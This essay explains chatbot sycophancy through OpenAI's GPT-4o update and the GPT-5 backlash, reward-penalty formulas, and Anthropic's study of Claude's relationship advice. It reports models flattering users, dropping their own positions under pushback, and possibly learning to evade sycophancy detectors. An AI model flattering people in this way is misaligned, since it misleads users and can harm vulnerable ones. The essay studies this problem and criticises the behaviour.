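The flattery was easy to see. In *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes ChatGPT's reply to a plan to sell excrement on a stick as a joke gift. The reply called the plan "genius" and praised the user's thinking on production, safety and marketing. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that when another user mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential".

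Besides the new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the update included changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

Adding a new reward can make a flattering answer outscore a frank one, even if developers leave the old reward unchanged. Suppose the main reward scores the frank answer one point higher, while a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. If the main reward has 80% of the weight, the frank answer leads by half a point. If the two rewards have equal weight, the flattering answer leads by a quarter of a point. OpenAI doesn't give its actual weights.

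Before the launch, OpenAI had tested the new version with a small number of users. It looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used the chatbot, and the results were good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *The New York Times*, and four of them said that users preferred this version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

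According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the model felt off and opened a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI describes a milder warning, in which some expert testers found the model slightly off but worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the company's pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because the trial users had liked it, and has since called that decision wrong.

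These events partly support the idea that people like the flaw. In a short trial, ordinary users approved of a version that flattered them more. The flaw was also visible, since some employees sensed a problem before the launch and many users complained within days.

It is less clear that the trial users liked the flattery itself. OpenAI had also tried to improve the model's science, coding and intuition, so some users might have preferred the new version for its code despite the compliments. OpenAI doesn't mention asking these users whether they had noticed any flattery.

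The people who complained may not have been typical either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe them as OpenAI's most vocal users. Some of them tested the chatbot with deliberately silly plans, which made undeserved praise much easier to recognise than it would be for someone who believed in their own idea.

The episode is also weak evidence that the thumbs reward caused the problem, because OpenAI made several changes at once. The company calls its explanation an early assessment. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

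Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and these included the late-March version that OpenAI restored. If OpenAI added the thumbs reward only in April, that reward can't explain the flattery in March. But in its shorter post, the company treats thumbs feedback as a routine part of training, so it is hard to tell how much had changed.

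OpenAI also doesn't say where its main reward came from. If it came partly from paid raters, their ratings were limiting a flaw that users' clicks encouraged. The update would then be evidence about the users who click, but not about human raters in general.

### GPT-5 and the users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to flatter less. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored the model's answers in conversations representative of real use and rewarded it for being less sycophantic. It also trained GPT-5 to respond differently to examples that would normally lead a model to agree too much.

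OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that the share of sycophantic replies to prompts designed to elicit sycophancy fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. The system card appears to give the same results as scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o, 0.052 for the fast version of GPT-5 and 0.040 for the version that reasons before answering. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common with the fast version than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

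This large drop is what one would expect if rewards matter. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, and OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on a sycophancy score before testing it for sycophancy. If similar graders produced the training scores and the test results, the model may have learned to avoid the flattery those graders detect while keeping subtler kinds.

OpenAI acknowledges that reducing sycophancy can lower user satisfaction, though it doesn't say by how much. It also says GPT-5 made other measurable gains. Many users were unhappy because OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, whose author said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression and had a warmth that felt human.

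Within a week, OpenAI let paying users choose GPT-4o again. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) covers the reversal. Altman wrote that the company had underestimated how much people cared about some of GPT-4o's qualities, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. OpenAI also made GPT-5 more approachable.

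It is hard to say how much of this was a demand for flattery. OpenAI had replaced the menu of models with a system that chose one automatically, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* describes people whose routines the change disrupted. OpenAI (2026) says that some paying users wanted more time to move their creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

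Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the week GPT-4o disappeared. The Free Press Journal reports that over 33% described the chatbot as more than a tool and 22% as a companion. These posts came from people who cared enough to write about the model, so the percentages don't apply to users in general.

People can miss a chatbot's warmth without wanting it to agree with them. In the experiments on quarrels, a friendlier tone did little to convince people that they were in the right. Still, GPT-4o's flattery had been public knowledge for over three months when people asked for the model back, so many of them had probably heard about it. They may have thought the flattery didn't affect their own conversations, or decided they could tolerate it.

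Other users disliked the warmer GPT-5 for opposite reasons. One person quoted by Search Engine Journal found its kindness "surface-level" compared with GPT-4o's. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, someone complained that "Great question!" had started appearing in answers. A single default can't suit both, which is one reason OpenAI now lets people choose a personality. The company said the four personalities it introduced with GPT-5 met its internal standard on sycophancy.

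OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That could still be a lot of people, since ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. The figure also understates the model's appeal, because free users couldn't choose it and OpenAI had made its newer models warmer in response to the complaints.

A petition to keep GPT-4o gathered over 20,000 signatures. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that people were trying to recreate it. OpenAI says on its help page, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, that developers can still use the model, although The Free Press Journal had reported that they would lose access too.

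### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

A developer can keep the ordinary reward and subtract points for sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman did this using the reward model's own internal activity. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads this activity and gives each answer a sycophancy score. The new reward was

$$\text{new reward} = \text{old reward} - \lambda \times \text{sycophancy score}$$

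where λ sets the size of the penalty. They chose λ so that the penalty typically varied three-quarters as much as the original reward did between comments on the same poem. With this penalty, picking the highest-scoring comments made the chatbot less sycophantic instead of more.

Papadatos and Freedman used the new reward to choose among finished answers, not to train a chatbot. Training on it might teach a chatbot to flatter in ways the probe doesn't detect. They also left the trade-off between reducing sycophancy and maintaining general performance for later research, so the effect on raters' approval is unknown.

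*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement with false claims more common. For a single prompt, it is

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\;\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}\right)$$

with β as the strength of training and the m's as the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers, as before. If correcting answers already have more weight, the penalty is zero.

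In the breakfast example, raters choose an agreeing answer 60% of the time, which puts it 0.405 points ahead. The formula gives a penalty of 0.405 at any strength of training, which cancels the raters' preference and leaves the chatbot agreeing 30% of the time, as it did at the start. The developer needs a larger penalty to make it agree less often.

We can also calculate how much this lowers raters' approval. The table shows the result of training with β = 5. The last column shows how often raters would prefer an answer from a chatbot trained without the penalty to one from the chatbot trained with it.

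| Penalty for agreeing | Agreement after training | Raters prefer the chatbot without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 54% | 52% |
| 0.405 | 30% | 55% |
| 0.81 | 5% | 57% |

The penalty lowers raters' approval only modestly because their preference for agreement was modest. Even if the penalty removed agreement completely, raters would choose the flattering chatbot in only about 58% of these comparisons.

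The calculation assumes that the developer can tell when a user is wrong and when an answer agrees with the user. Shapira and colleagues point out that agreement is often implicit, so a detector may confuse a neutral answer with a soft endorsement. A chatbot in training may also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Deciding which users are wrong is even harder when they ask for personal advice. Penalizing all agreement would discourage the chatbot from agreeing with users who are right.

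Shapira and colleagues describe their penalty as theoretical. They think reducing sycophancy is fairly easy with a reliable detector, and that the more important question is whether developers can do so without losing the other benefits of preference training.

### New examples and written rules

Developers can also show a model examples of the behaviour they want. After finding that instruction tuning made Google's models agree with users more, Wei and colleagues wrote artificial examples in which the right answer didn't depend on the user's opinion. As Papadatos and Freedman summarise the results, training four models on these examples reduced sycophancy by an average of 20% on survey questions about language research, but didn't help with questions about philosophy or politics. The models had apparently learned to ignore the user's opinion only on one kind of question.

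A written rule has no effect unless the developer uses it in training, testing or the instructions the chatbot receives. OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the April update. But nobody was checking for sycophancy before launch, and the training rewards evidently didn't enforce the rule strongly enough.

On the Sunday after the release, OpenAI added a rule to ChatGPT's system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before each conversation. Willison compared the old and new versions and found that OpenAI had replaced an instruction to "match the user's vibe" with one to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the line about the user's vibe hadn't caused the problem.

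OpenAI says it meant the new prompt to reduce much of the harm quickly while the company restored the earlier model, but it gives no measurements. The GPT-5 system card says that system prompts are easy to change but affect answers less than post-training does. That may be why OpenAI also accounted for sycophancy in GPT-5's reward.

### Asking later, and asking rested raters

People might rate an answer differently once they know how the advice turned out. The owner of the breakfast service may give answer A a thumbs up that day, then regret it three months later when the money has run out. In Anthropic's study of real conversations, people who had acted against their own judgment gave far fewer thumbs up than average.

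After the April update, OpenAI said it would change how it collects and uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". The change could reduce the reward for flattery that people later regret, but the company gave no figures for its effect. The change wouldn't help people who never discover the mistake, such as the users in Anthropic's study who kept their false beliefs.

The choice of long-term satisfaction measure also matters. Trial users were more likely to prefer the April version of GPT-4o's answers and more likely to return each day, so OpenAI would have rewarded the same model if it had used daily return as its long-term measure. To learn how a chatbot's advice turned out, a developer would have to ask people what happened after they took it. Anthropic has suggested follow-up interviews, but for research, not as a training reward.

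The raters' condition could also affect the signal. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that raters under chronic stress may come to prefer different answers, perhaps those that offer quick, strong emotional validation. Suppose rested raters choose a flattering answer 45% of the time and stressed raters choose it 60% of the time. If each group makes half of the choices, the flattering answer is chosen 52.5% of the time overall. The reward model would then score flattery slightly higher, even though rested raters more often chose the other answer.

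Collecting more ratings under the same conditions wouldn't correct this, because the errors don't cancel out. Checking whether raters agree wouldn't reveal it either, if they all work under the same strain. An audit could compare the same people's choices after different amounts or kinds of work. That is hard with public data, which often includes the time of each choice but rarely includes reliable rater identities and almost never shows what a rater had been working on before.

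The paper offers predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no results. Most public evidence about strain comes from people who label harmful content, and there is much less about people who compare chatbot answers. If the hypothesis is right, better working conditions could reduce the flaw, and the main drawback would be the expense rather than lower user approval.

### Claude's advice on relationships

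Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured how often its chatbot is sycophantic in ordinary use. Researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user. In about 38,000 of those, people asked what they should do in their own lives. A version of Claude graded each conversation on whether the chatbot pushed back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly.

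Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the total, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. Typically, Claude agreed that someone's partner was at fault after hearing only one side, or helped a user read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

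Anthropic suggests that pressure from users is part of the reason Claude is more sycophantic in conversations about relationships. People pushed back against Claude in 21% of those conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But if pushback has the same effect on every topic, the extra pushback would raise the sycophancy rate for relationships by only about half a percentage point. Most of the difference must then come from something else, such as one-sided stories or the subject itself.

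The researchers then wrote artificial conversations about relationships, imitating the ways people push back. In training, Claude gave two answers to each conversation, and another copy of Claude graded how well the answers followed the principles Anthropic has written for Claude. Humans did not choose between answers in this step.

Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, on relationship questions, and it also improved on other topics. One user asked whether some text messages seemed anxious and clingy. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, changed its verdict when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the messages weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

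Anthropic tested the new models by having them continue conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had already been sycophantic, so the result doesn't show that the rate in everyday use fell from 25% to about 12%. The test is hard because Claude tends to stay consistent with what it has already said. But it may also favour the new models, because the researchers picked conversations where the old ones had failed.

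Many other things changed between the two releases, and Anthropic says it can't tell how much the new training contributed. The grading is also automatic, though people checked a small sample of conversations that users had agreed to share. Anthropic gives no figures on whether users liked the franker answers less.

### Chatbots from 2023 and now

Sycophancy has clearly persisted, but it's harder to say how much it has decreased. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when a user challenged it. In a 2026 study, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where people pushed back. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 2023 test used factual questions the researchers chose, while the 2026 study covered whatever people asked about their own lives. A fair comparison would put the same questions to old and new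 models.

Comparisons between neighbouring releases are more useful. GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o on OpenAI's test, and Opus 4.7 was less sycophantic than Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's. Both developers had trained against sycophancy and reported their own results, so independent tests of the same models would be valuable.

One independent study suggests that GPT-5 remained quite sycophantic after OpenAI trained it to be less so. Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-5 and other chatbots on personal advice, and all of them took the user's side far more often than people did. OpenAI may have removed much of the effusive praise that its own test detects without removing the tendency to take the user's side.

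Chatbots also differ greatly in how often they agree inappropriately. At least one of the models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested almost never did, which would be hard to explain if people's liking for agreement made the flaw unavoidable. Developers seem to have a lot of control over how often it happens.

### The commercial reason to keep users pleased

A developer may lose business by reducing flattery. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 OpenAI began tracking how often people used the chatbot, which some colleagues found controversial. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

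Measures like this can preserve flattery even if no training reward favours it. For the April update, OpenAI made many versions of GPT-4o, narrowed them down with tests of intelligence and safety, and tried a handful on users. Choosing the version users like best is a form of best-of-N sampling in which the company picks a whole chatbot instead of a single answer. If the versions differ in how much they flatter users, and users like being flattered, the most flattering version is more likely to be chosen.

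Even a weak preference could decide such a trial. In the table above, the chatbot without a penalty wins 57% of comparisons against the one with the largest penalty. If one conversation in ten gives a chatbot the chance to agree with a false claim, and the two versions are otherwise equal, the chatbot without a penalty would win about 50.7% of all comparisons. Few users would notice the difference, but a trial with 100,000 comparisons would very likely detect it, and a company that launches whichever version wins would choose the more flattering one.

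OpenAI's behaviour after GPT-5 suggests that this pressure is real. The company brought back GPT-4o within days, after some people had cancelled their subscriptions in protest. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* describes OpenAI as caught between a commercial interest in keeping people hooked and growing public concern about their mental health. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. One goal he shared was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

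OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the reporters that the company pays attention to whether people return, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. That is partly right, since people also return to a chatbot that fixes their code, and a target for daily users doesn't require flattery. The reports about internal decisions come partly from anonymous employees and concern only one company.

Flattery can harm a developer too. OpenAI had to publicly withdraw the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits by late 2025. The company also released GPT-5 knowing that reducing sycophancy could make users less satisfied.

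The commercial motive therefore seems strong enough to make developers restore some of what users miss, but they still try to correct the flaw. Whether a flawed model is released depends largely on who can stop a launch. After the April update, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for holding back a release, even when user trials look good. Under that rule, the objections from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone could have stopped the April version.
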